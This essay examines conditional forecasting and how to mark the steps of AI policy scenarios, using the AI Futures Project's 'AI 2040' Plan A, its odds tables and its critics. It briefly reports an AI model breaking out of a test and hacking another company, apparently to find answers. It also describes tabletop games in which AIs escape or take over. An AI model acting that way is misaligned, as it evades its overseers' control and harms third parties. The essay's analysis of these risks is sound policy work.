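Some conditional questions don't have this problem, because nobody wants to know the effect of the condition. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the evaluators at METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI-driven acceleration would be given various hypothetical test results. The test results don't cause acceleration, but a government needs the conditional probability because it will see the results and have to decide what to expect.

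A probability that assumes safeguards does not always measure their effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain milestones. With safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell almost back to 0.3 percent. A policymaker can read that drop as the effect of the safeguards if the experts imagined a government adding them to an otherwise identical world. If they imagined the sort of world that adopts such safeguards, with more careful governments and companies, part of the drop comes from that extra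 care.

Karger and colleagues separated the two kinds of question more clearly. The economists in their study expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario. But they attributed only about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The rest would presumably have happened anyway, through ageing for example. A headline that AI would cut participation by seven points would confuse a forecast given rapid AI with the effect of rapid AI.

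Respondents also estimated how much each of six policies would change growth and participation, once for the future as a whole and once for the rapid scenario. This puts the "if we" question to them directly, so they know it is about the policy, though they may still answer it badly.

Asking for both kinds of forecast let the researchers check each person's answers for consistency. The probabilities for the three scenarios had to add up to one, and the overall forecast had to fit with the forecasts for each scenario. An economist who expects growth of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 percent in the three scenarios can't expect 4 percent overall. When answers clashed, the researchers invited people to revise them. The survey also suggested that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will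 come. The sample is a reason for caution, since the researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 69 economists and 52 AI professionals.

Conditional questions can also show which steps of an argument deserve attention. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of forecasting questions leading up to human extinction caused by AI by 2100. A question is informative if its answer would change the forecast. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2030. The question of whether it happens is worth watching if they would move to 8 percent after the event and 2 percent without it, but not if they would move only to 5.1 or 4.9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that questions from these trees that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times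 as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, although only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used this approach in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* to study two groups who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates, while theoretical arguments mostly would not. The worried group cared more about how alignment research turned out. The two groups generally differed on which questions mattered most, so a single event could change one group's forecast a lot and the other's very little.

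## What use is a plan that its authors think unlikely?

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A without expecting governments to follow it. Readers can easily confuse a plan's adoption probability, the chance that governments put it into practice, with its outcome probability, the chance of a given result if they do. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A also needs to know how much their effort could raise the adoption probability.

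### The published odds

Lifland compared the main plans in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*, and Hamamoto reports the figures. Five of the six authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The outcome estimates are Lifland's alone and assume that the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. Takeover here means that AIs with goals nobody intended seize control.

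| Plan | What the United States does | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with other countries and opens AI research to view | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Buys time by regulating its own companies, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
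| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The ranges show disagreement between the authors. One gave Plan A 3 percent and another gave it 15, so no author forecast "3 to 15 percent". For Plan D, Larsen said 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Dean each said 30, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. Plan S, an indefinite halt, has no row because the authors counted it under "other".

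Lifland's outcome estimates differ so much partly because the plans leave such different amounts of time for safety work. Under Plan A, about six years pass between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over, and people do about a million researcher-years of safety work. Under Plan D, the gap is one year and people do 200 researcher-years of safety work.

Hamamoto's guide originally gave 42 percent as the team's estimated chance of success, and he later corrected it. The figure applies only if governments attempt the plan. Multiplying it by the 3 to 15 percent odds of adoption gives a 1.3 to 6.3 percent chance that governments attempt Plan A and a great future follows.

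80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, gives a different range in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July 2026. The interview's summary puts the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5 to 20 percent. This is broader than Plan A alone, since a deal that kept some research secret might count as something like it. The authors' views were also changing. In July an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. In early August, Lawfare's interviewer said that Kokotajlo had since raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20. That revision could explain why the top of the range is higher, but not why the bottom rose from 3 to 5.

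### What a point of adoption is worth

For a campaigner who wants only to avoid takeover and accepts Lifland's outcome estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 points. Moving it to domestic regulation (Plan C+) instead raises the chance by 0.01 × (45 − 25) = 0.20 points.

0.47 / 0.20 = 2.35

Moving one percentage point of probability to Plan A is therefore worth as much as moving 2.35 points to C+. A campaign for Plan A does as much good as a campaign for C+ if it shifts 0.43 points for every point the C+ campaign would have shifted. This calculation is the same whether Plan A starts at 3 percent or 15, so a low adoption probability doesn't count against the plan. It doesn't count in the plan's favor either, because it may be impossible to make an unlikely plan more likely.

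The result depends on several premises:

- Avoiding takeover is all that matters.
- Both campaigns cost the same and take all their points from the race.
- Governments that a campaign only just persuades would carry out the plan as well as the ones Lifland had in mind.
- His figures describe what each plan would cause, as opposed to what tends to accompany it.

The first premise matters little. Using the chance of a great future instead gives (42 − 10) / (25 − 10) = 2.13.

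The assumption about where the points come from matters much more. A campaign for Plan A could use up money, staff and politicians' attention that would otherwise go to domestic regulation. Each point that C+ loses to the race lowers safety by 0.20 points, so a campaign that gains one point for Plan A does net harm if C+ loses more than 2.35 points as a result. That could easily happen if Congress has time for only one serious AI bill.

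A plan's starting odds can still matter indirectly, because they can affect how much a campaign raises its chances. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of any plan it backs by 1.1. If C+ starts at 16 percent (odds of 16 to 84), it rises to 17.3 percent, which adds 0.26 points of safety. Plan A would rise from 3 percent to only 3.3 percent, adding 0.14 points, but from 15 percent it would rise to 16.3 percent, adding 0.59. Two authors who disagreed only about Plan A's starting odds could then correctly give opposite advice, if one put its chances below about 6 percent and the other above. Real campaigns may not work like this, since an obscure plan can gain its first supporters easily or not at all.

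Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team ruled out proposals like "Listen to us and do everything we say forever" as politically impossible. From the plans they could imagine politicians adopting, they chose the one they thought best rather than the most likely one. This is reasonable if a campaign can make such a plan more likely to be adopted, but a plan can be imaginable without meeting that condition.

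### If governments adopt half of it

Governments rarely adopt a plan in full. The team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and about ten began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than the others. That is encouraging, but the organisers had assumed that the hardest step, reaching the agreement, was already done.

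In one of these games, the players limited the computing power used for AI development but did not make the research public. They cut computing power so far that few people could work with the AIs, and safety research barely advanced. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. In another game, the AIs did what their developers wanted, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

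The value of a deal that might collapse depends on what follows the collapse. If the world simply returns to the race, with its 25 percent chance of avoiding takeover, Plan A matches C+ when the deal has a 43 percent chance of holding:

0.43 × 72 + 0.57 × 25 = 45

If the renewed race is worse, with perhaps a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover, the deal needs a 56 percent chance of holding. The project's analysis, as Friedman reported it, implies about 52 percent over ten years, which lies between the two thresholds. This calculation somewhat understates the case for Plan A, since Lifland's 72 percent presumably allows for some collapses, and a deal that fails in its ninth year still provides most of the extra time. But it shows that which plan is better could depend on what happens after a collapse.

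Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the chips that would accumulate during the deal "dry tinder" for a faster race. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than having no deal, because scientists would have learned more and governments would probably destroy the new data centres. When the interviewer asked whether governments would really wreck their own economies, he agreed that they might be "too chicken" if the danger seemed modest. Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres but allow better algorithms, which Kokotajlo called very reasonable. Its main drawback is that governments can't undo advances in algorithms the way they can switch off data centres.

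Other plans could go wrong too. The team worries that politicians would adopt Plan B's sabotage without its slowdown, which would be worse than an ordinary race. The team thinks Plan S would be harder for inexpert regulators to botch because it is simpler, but that the plan would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. A domestic law doesn't depend on a foreign partner, though a later Congress could repeal it.

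### How far to trust the authors' odds

Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors' figures support the claim that Plan A is better much more strongly than they support any claim about how much better. According to Hamamoto, their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A range from 70 to 81 percent. For the race, they range from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt), on looser assumptions than Lifland's. Replacing the race with Plan A would therefore add 60 to 71 percentage points using Kokotajlo's estimate for the race, but only 15 to 26 using Greenblatt's.

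The authors also disagree about Plan C. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover under it at about 20 percent, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70. They worked on the document together, so outside experts would probably disagree even more.

The label "Plan A" can also refer to different things. Greenblatt (2025) had already set out plans A to E, with a takeover risk of 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. That Plan A also involved about ten years of international cooperation, but 7 percent is far below the 19 to 30 percent implied by the *AI 2040* authors' estimates. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo cited roughly a 15 percent chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A, which sounds like a broader event than takeover and so ought to be at least as likely. Perhaps some of these figures describe the plan working as designed and others an ordinary attempt at it.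 A reader who compared them directly could wrongly infer a change of mind from figures that measure different things.

The authors have an obvious interest in the outcome estimates, because they designed Plan A to solve the problems they consider most important and then scored it against plans they had sketched in less detail. Their interest in the adoption odds is less clear, because a high figure makes the plan look realistic while a low one protects them if nothing happens. They do publish some awkward conclusions, including that Plan S might be better than Plan A and that their preferred plan could easily end in takeover. This is good evidence that they are honest, but their forecasts about treaties could still be badly wrong.

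Outside estimates of the plan's chances would help, but critics have mostly given opinions without probabilities. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that an economy could grow by 50 percent in one year, but that doesn't address whether governments would sign a deal. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* does give a probability for one of the plan's premises. Its author is about 70 percent confident that Plan A would lead to many AIs of roughly equal ability, and thinks the team is too sure of this. Forecasters with no stake in the plan could estimate the chance that American and Chinese inspectors are in each other's data centres by the end of 2030 and, separately, what would happen if they were.

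### Objections to recommending it

Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a common reaction to the scenario as "Never gonna happen". He answers "Not with that attitude" and says that if the critics are right, they should get to work on an alternative. Some versions of this objection are harder to answer than others.

One objection to such a plan is that too much has to go right. Kokotajlo concedes that a major deal with China, a significant slowdown by AI companies and full publication of their research are each unlikely, and that the last is probably the least likely. All three together are less likely still, though a government that had signed the deal would find the other two easier. But the plan doesn't need all three to be useful. Kokotajlo's first priority is preventing a runaway automation of AI research. His second is transparency, and he says that "a lot of transparency" would be enough for that.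 The objection is therefore stronger against the story, in which everything has to happen, than against a campaign that would accept part of it.

Another version of the objection is that no American president would accept the plan. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed things. He points out that the Trump administration, which had opposed licensing AI, quickly ordered controls on an Anthropic model when it feared users could get around the model's safeguards. This shows that a government can reverse itself, but a president can restrict an American company much more easily than admit Chinese inspectors.

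The AI Futures Project also argues that pessimism is partly self-fulfilling. It wants to advocate something good instead of the lesser evil, and writes, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." The same is true of many unlikely plans, including Plan S, so this argument doesn't help people choose which one to unite behind. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and stable.

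Scott Alexander proposes a use for Plan A that doesn't depend on anyone adopting it. Hamamoto reports that he wants it to be a minimum standard for politicians' proposals, so that voters can ask why a candidate's plan would leave people less safe than Plan A. The team similarly asks critics to compare Plan A with existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody faces hard choices. That is fair as long as the same assumptions apply to both sides of the comparison. A bill that gains two months looks weak beside Plan A's decade, but the bill has to get through an actual Congress, while Plan A assumes a wise American government.

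The most serious version of the objection is that ambitious plans draw support away from modest ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised *AI 2040* for accepting that the United States can't regulate AI until China does the same. If readers come to believe this, the scenario could weaken support for domestic regulation. Kokotajlo largely agrees and now thinks such regulation should come first.

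One proposal the team published in August 2026 would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power for serving customers and 25 percent for safety work that outsiders can see. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

If domestic regulation leads towards an international deal, the choice between the two matters less to campaigners. Suppose that one in five governments that adopted C+ went on to Plan A and gained its full benefits. A point of C+ would then be worth 0.25 points of safety instead of 0.20, and a point of Plan A would be worth 1.85 points of C+ instead of 2.35. Plan A would still be worth more per point, but starting with domestic regulation would avoid having to persuade China first.

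### Preparing for the cases where one can win

Some people defend work on unlikely plans by saying that effort should go where it can change the result. If nothing can be done about a full-speed race, they argue, it makes sense to prepare for a future in which governments cooperate. The forum post *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes a related point about when AI will arrive, arguing that people choosing which timelines to work on must consider both how much they could improve the future and how likely humanity is to avoid takeover by default.

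The value of preparing for a future depends on how likely that future is, as well as on how much the preparation would help. If governments have a 10 percent chance of cooperating, and preparation would raise the chance of a good result by 30 percentage points when they do, it raises the overall chance by 3 points. Work that would add 5 points in a race, which has a 40 percent chance of happening, raises the overall chance by 2. But the advantage of preparing for the less likely future disappears quickly if the planner keeps adding convenient assumptions. If a plan requires a wise president, a willing China and easy alignment, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the future it prepares for has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

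The best reason to prepare for Plan A may be that a crisis could make it much more likely within a few weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo lowered his probability of the race by ten percentage points and raised that of Plan A by three. If the other seven went to C+, Lifland's estimates imply that the chance of avoiding takeover rose by 0.03 × 47 + 0.07 × 20 = 2.8 points, which is more than most campaigns could hope to achieve.

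In the team's exercises, the United States and China quite often agree to shut down their AI projects, though not in most games. They usually do it too late, after a very capable AI has escaped. Three or four games ended with an international body cautiously rebuilding AI, a small secret project racing ahead in one or both countries, and a rogue AI moving between laptops to avoid capture. These are only games, but they suggest leaders might suddenly want a plan and have little time to write one.

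Preparation would make such a plan less disruptive. Kokotajlo says that governments could stop AI training today by sending inspectors to check that the chips are cold and switched off, but customers would lose the services that run on those chips. Verification devices would let data centres keep serving customers while training was halted. He estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that a crash programme would take six to 18 months. If governments waited for a crisis to start, they would have to keep the chips off for that long or do without checks. The devices would be useful if governments wanted any verified limit on training, which is more likely than Plan A as written.

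Intelligence analysts use a method called high-impact, low-probability analysis for events like this. They don't need to agree first on how likely the event is, because the purpose is to notice it early. They define the event precisely and work out several ways it could happen. For each one, they list the triggers and the early signs that it has begun, then look for anything that could make a bad outcome less likely or a good one more likely.

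For Plan A, the event could be a verified halt to training by both countries before 2030. One route starts with an escaped AI that frightens both governments. In another, the United States regulates its own AI companies, then invites China to match the rules. In a third, China makes the first move because its leaders conclude that they can't catch up and that superintelligence is only a few years away. Emergency talks between the two governments about an AI incident might be a sign of the first route, and Chinese officials asking how inspections would work might be a sign of the third.

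Chip smuggling could block all three. Kokotajlo points out that if Beijing can't account for some of its own chips because they were smuggled in, it can't prove that no secret project is using them, so a deal that both sides want could fail. He would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them. Governments could make that choice now, however likely they think Plan A is.

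## How should each step of a scenario be marked?

An official who wanted to act on one part of Plan A now, such as chip tracking, would need to know how sure the AI Futures Project is that tracking works and how much of the plan depends on it. The story alone doesn't show either. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team admits that a scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about or which details the rest depends on, so debates can get stuck on minor points. Putting the odds into the story would be awkward, as in the team's example, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

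The team's remedy is to put the explanations in supplements, expandable boxes and footnotes, and *AI 2040* has plenty of these. AI Futures Project lists 17 supplements on its front page, counting the FAQ, and groups three of them under the heading "Speculative Analysis", which is a useful confidence label. Yet *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* still finds it unclear "what parts of the scenario are predictions and which ones are hopes".

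Authors can put labels in a supplement, but they also need rules about what a label should contain. People who produce intelligence assessments, government models, climate reports, grant investigations and military plans have developed such rules for their own work.

### Rules that other fields already use

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

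Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis, defines probability words such as "likely". It also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would change if it were false. Where they can, they should also name indicators that would change their judgment.

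The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own fixed vocabulary, and the two don't match.

| Term | US intelligence analysts | IPCC authors |
|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
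| Almost no chance, or exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". Scenario authors could use either scale, but they need to print the percentage range for each term.

Both groups distinguish the probability of an event from confidence in a finding. IPCC authors rate their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but very low confidence in any probability given for a treaty between the United States and China. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy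 to misread.

Two other pieces of IPCC guidance suit AI scenarios especially well. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. And when one finding depends on another, they should consider rating the cause and the effect separately, since they may know little about whether the cause will happen. An author could then express low confidence that governments will adopt a plan and medium confidence in what would follow if they did.

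In 2012 British ministers cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after officials found errors in their own modelling. In response, the Treasury published the Aqua Book, the government's guidance on analysis, in 2015. It asks analysts to keep a log of their assumptions. Departments' templates for these logs often have analysts rate each assumption on the quality of the evidence and on how much the result would change if the assumption were wrong. Assumptions with weak evidence and a large effect need attention first. The Aqua Book also says that checking should be proportionate to what is at stake, so analysts can leave trivial details out of the log.

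Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is less formal. Muehlhauser wants writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to show which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and to say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support might be careful study of the evidence, an expert's passing remark, or a hunch. This would help with scenarios, where a figure from a detailed model looks the same on the page as one author's guess.

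RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had to plan through the end of the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions of an existing plan and pick out the load-bearing ones that are also vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that indicate the assumption is weakening. They then plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails.

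Larsen's case for building more data centres during the deal, for example, fails if any one of its three premises is false, according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, so all three are load-bearing. One premise is that each side's new data centres would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. The scenario puts China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia to ensure this. The premise looks vulnerable, because a country that has spent trillions of dollars on machines will want to protect them. A signpost might be China asking Canada for permission to guard its sites. As a shaping action, the two governments could ban such guards in the original agreement. As a hedge, they could build fewer data centres.

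### Combining the rules

No organisation seems to have published an agreed standard for marking the steps of an AI scenario. The scheme below combines the five sets of rules, and nobody has tested it on readers. Authors would apply it only to the steps that matter most to their conclusions, perhaps 10 or 20 in a long scenario.

| Entry | What the authors write | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
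| Label | Predicted, assumed, advocated or illustrative | Directive 203's separation of information, assumptions and judgments |
| Condition | Which earlier steps must happen first | The IPCC's advice to rate causes and effects separately |
| Confidence | A probability with its range, and how good the evidence is | Directive 203, the IPCC and *Reasoning Transparency* |
| Load-bearing or not | Which conclusion would change without the step | Assumption-based planning and the Aqua Book's log |
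| What would show it wrong | Something people could observe, with a date where possible | RAND's signposts and Directive 203's indicators |

Take the invented story in which an AI system shuts down part of a power grid in 2028 and two frightened governments agree to pause training in 2029. If the author is advising both governments, the notes beside the two steps might read:

> This scenario assumes a blackout in 2028 and assigns it no probability. The assumption doesn't depend on any earlier step. Later steps depend on the blackout because fear of another one makes the governments sign. This would be wrong if a blackout would make them race harder.

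> The scenario recommends a 2029 agreement to both governments. The agreement depends on the blackout and is unlikely even if the blackout happens (20–45 percent), though the evidence is thin. The scenario relies on this step. The recommendation would be wrong if inspectors could not check a pause, or if a third country would take the lead.

The "confidence" entry for a step depends on its label. A predicted step needs a probability, given its conditions. An assumed step doesn't need one, though readers will reasonably want to know if the author thinks it is close to impossible. An advocated step needs a probability of adoption and a probability of the outcome. Illustrative details need only the label.

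The author has to say which conclusion a "load-bearing" step supports, because a step can be essential to the plot but irrelevant to the advice, or the reverse. To test whether a recommendation depends on a step, the author can ask whether it would still stand if the step failed. The AI Futures Project has done something similar for the odds it gives the rival plans. Hamamoto quotes the team as saying that the specific estimates "aren't load-bearing to our recommendation of Plan A", though the high-level conclusions are. A reader who disputes one of the figures therefore knows that a small change to it won't change the advice.

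The last entry also depends on the label. If an event never happens, that counts against a predicted step but not, by itself, against an assumed or advocated one.

### Seven steps of *AI 2040*

The entries below apply the scheme to *AI 2040*, based on what its authors and contributors have written. "Unclear" means that the text supports more than one label. If the authors haven't said what would show that a step is wrong, the last column is a suggestion.

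| Step | Label | Depends on | Confidence | Load-bearing? | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, companies fully automate AI research by 2030 | Unclear: one author's forecast, which the story takes as given | No major government action | Even odds for Larsen when the project began; Kokotajlo expects it sooner | The exact year isn't; the deal coming before automation is | Automation before a deal could start, or progress slow enough for gentler policies to work |
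| The United States offers China a deal in 2029 | Advocated | A president who wants one | 3–15% for Plan A as a whole | Yes | The offer would make people less safe, or no president could make it |
| China accepts | Predicted, but unclear how strongly | The offer, and a large American lead | "Plausible", with no figure | Yes | China catches up, or its leaders see the danger and still refuse |
| Both countries declare their computing power and hide no more than about 1% | Declaring is advocated; the 1% is predicted | A signed deal and working inspections | No figure for this step | Yes | Trial inspections that miss much more than 1% |
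| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Predicted | Plan A in force | Low for the figure, higher for a transformed economy | For the dividend, yes; for the slowdown, no | AI does a fifth of all work while growth stays ordinary |
| AI progress pauses at expert level from 2035 | Pausing is advocated; unclear whether its lasting until 2040 is predicted or assumed | The deal surviving until 2035 | Roughly even odds that the deal fails within ten years | Yes | Inspectors can't detect and stop a violation in time |
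| People hand final authority to AIs in 2040 | Unclear: the handover is advocated, but the date looks illustrative | Strong evidence that the AIs are trustworthy | No figure | The evidence is; the date isn't | No test can show that an AI is trustworthy |

The default timeline shows why a label has to name an exact event. In its launch announcement, AI Futures Project wrote that without the deal superintelligence would have arrived "in 2030, to be precise". But according to Hamamoto, 2030 is the year by which companies would have automated AI research, and the chapter on the full-speed race puts superintelligence in early 2031. The gap is small here, but it can be decades. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

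The default timeline also shows that a single outcome can't prove some forecasts wrong. If companies haven't automated AI research by the end of 2030, that won't refute Larsen, who gave automation by then only about even odds. The plan is more vulnerable to the actual timing. If automation comes in 2028, there will be no deal to slow it, and if it is decades away, a decade of international inspections may be unnecessary. hardlyworking1 wanted the team to say more about what happens if progress is slower than it expects, and filling in the "load-bearing" entry would have made the team address this.

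A label on a forecast also needs a date. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for automated coding to earlier dates, but the story still has the timeline that the team chose when it started writing.

The label on the American offer has also become dated. The team still advocates the offer, but according to Hamamoto, the team suggested in August 2026 that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and extend the rules to other countries later. The note beside the 2029 offer should mention this, because it changes what an American official would do next.

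### Where one label isn't enough

The team calls China's acceptance "plausible", which is as vague as "serious possibility". One reader might take it to mean 15 percent and another 60. The team's reasons for this judgment are clearer. The scenario assumes that in 2029 the United States has a significant lead in AI and a large advantage in computing power, so China has good reason to fear falling further behind.

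The critic doubts this. China was perhaps eight months behind in AI models when the scenario came out, and it leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, so its leaders may not believe they need one of the most invasive agreements in history. AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would significantly undermine its argument that China would want a deal. That concession would be a good entry for the last column, but it appears in a reply to a comment instead of beside the step. The reply adds that a smaller American lead would make the United States more willing to sign. Since a smaller lead could also make China less willing, an author who marked the offer and the acceptance separately would have to find a size of lead at which both governments want the deal.

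The project's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate how important superintelligence is and will change its position once it does. Friedman replies that the prediction could also fail because Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The FAQ's claim is hard to test if its defenders can interpret any refusal to hold talks as proof that China hasn't understood yet. A fair signpost would state in advance what would count as understanding, such as the Party's leaders publicly describing loss of control over AI as a threat to the country. If they did that and still turned down talks, their refusal would be evidence against the prediction.

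The compute declarations need two labels because they combine an action with a result. Requiring the declarations is a choice for governments, but the claim that neither side is hiding more than about 1 percent of AI computing power by the end of the first year is a prediction about how well the system works. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the share that inspectors could not track at 1.5 percent. By Hamamoto's figures, the difference is roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips). The scenario counts 2,800 H100-equivalents as 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the total is about 280 million, of which 1 percent is 2.8 million and 1.5 percent is 4.2 million.

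The reporting thresholds are harder to label. Declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 2,800. A legislator drafting a reporting law would want to know whether to copy the 10,000 threshold. It could be a considered recommendation or a round number chosen to make the chapter concrete, and a considered recommendation would deserve much more weight.

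The growth figures are easy to label because the team predicts them if the plan goes ahead. The team also states its confidence in them, though the statement is easy to miss. Hamamoto reports that the team is uncertain about the specific numbers, which come from its own economic model, but confident in the broad picture of AI transforming the economy. A note beside the 2032 chapter could have read "Predicted if Plan A is adopted. Low confidence in 50 percent; high confidence in growth far above normal. Not needed for the case for a slowdown." This would have helped with the loudest objection to the scenario. A critic who thinks that 50 percent is fantasy could still argue against the dividend, which grows with the economy, but would know that the objection doesn't undermine the verification scheme.

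### The pause and the handover

How long the 2035 pause lasts is the step that most needs a number, and the team's own analysis allows a rough one. That analysis, as Friedman reported it, gives the agreement about a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that the deal is still intact after *t* years is 0.52 to the power *t*/10:

- Six years, from 2029 to the start of the pause in 2035: 0.52^0.6 = 0.68
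- Eleven years, from 2029 to the handover in 2040: 0.52^1.1 = 0.49
- The last five years, if the deal is intact in 2035: 0.49 / 0.68 = 0.72

By this estimate, the deal is likely to last until the pause and has about even odds of lasting until the handover. If it reaches 2035, it will probably hold for the other five years. The risk surely isn't constant, since a deal might be weakest in its first months or under great strain in 2035, when the AIs become most valuable. But an author could put these three probabilities beside the relevant chapters to show readers that the story follows one of two roughly equally likely branches.

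Whether inspectors can stop a violation in time is a separate question. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if detecting a violation takes several days, the intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, might already be over. Or the country that broke the deal might copy its model and research results out of the data centres just before losing them. The danger grows with the number of chips. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents in the world, more than 200 times the total implied by the first year's declarations. So the mark "wrong if inspectors can't stop a violation in time" should include a time limit that gets shorter each year.

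The pause depends on the countries in the agreement, which the scenario calls the Consortium, continuing to make good decisions, but the story never presents this as a step. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. The critic can't tell whether the authors predict that the Consortium would act wisely or only hope so.

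The team's reply suggests a different label from either. The team wrote that it had debated how much structure to impose on the regulations, and that even if countries just had to muddle through case by case, research transparency and the threat to destroy data centres would significantly improve on the status quo. On that reading, the wise decisions illustrate how the system could work, and the team predicts only that the system would do better than no deal. That claim is much easier to defend, but it weakens the happy ending, which needs the decisions to be good and not just better than they would have been without a deal.

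The 2040 handover combines a recommendation, a condition and a date. Alexander says the AIs would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, while human leaders would still make policy. People would do this only once they were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, which the team speculates could be around 2040. Alexander also writes of spending about ten years on alignment with the expert-level AIs of the mid-2030s, but the story allows five. A reader who knew that the date was speculative and the condition was not would understand the advice as "wait until you are sure", but someone who knows only the title could easily think the authors want a handover in 2040 whether or not anyone is sure.

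### Objections to marking the steps

The labels should stay out of the prose, where they would ruin the story, but they could go in short notes in the margin. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios partly because people find them engaging and easy to understand, and few readers would get through a chapter with "predicted, 60 percent" after every sentence. *AI 2027* already uses its margin for a panel of figures such as its fictional company's revenue.

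The further a label is from its step, the fewer readers will see it. A side panel can hold the label and a few words on conditions and confidence. A footnote has room for the evidence behind an estimate, and an annex can hold the full log of assumptions and any models. The Plan A assumptions supplement is a good annex for the data-centre argument, and the Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios an assumptions section. But the critic of Plan A had read a good deal of the material and still couldn't separate the predictions from the hopes. In experiments with fiction, a general warning did nothing, but spotting errors one at a time helped somewhat. These results also favour putting the note beside the step.

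Busy policymakers may not read the story or the notes. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends giving them a clear list of high-level ideas they can scan quickly, and Hamamoto reports that the team added a one-page summary for them in September 2026. A table of seven marked steps would fit on the back.

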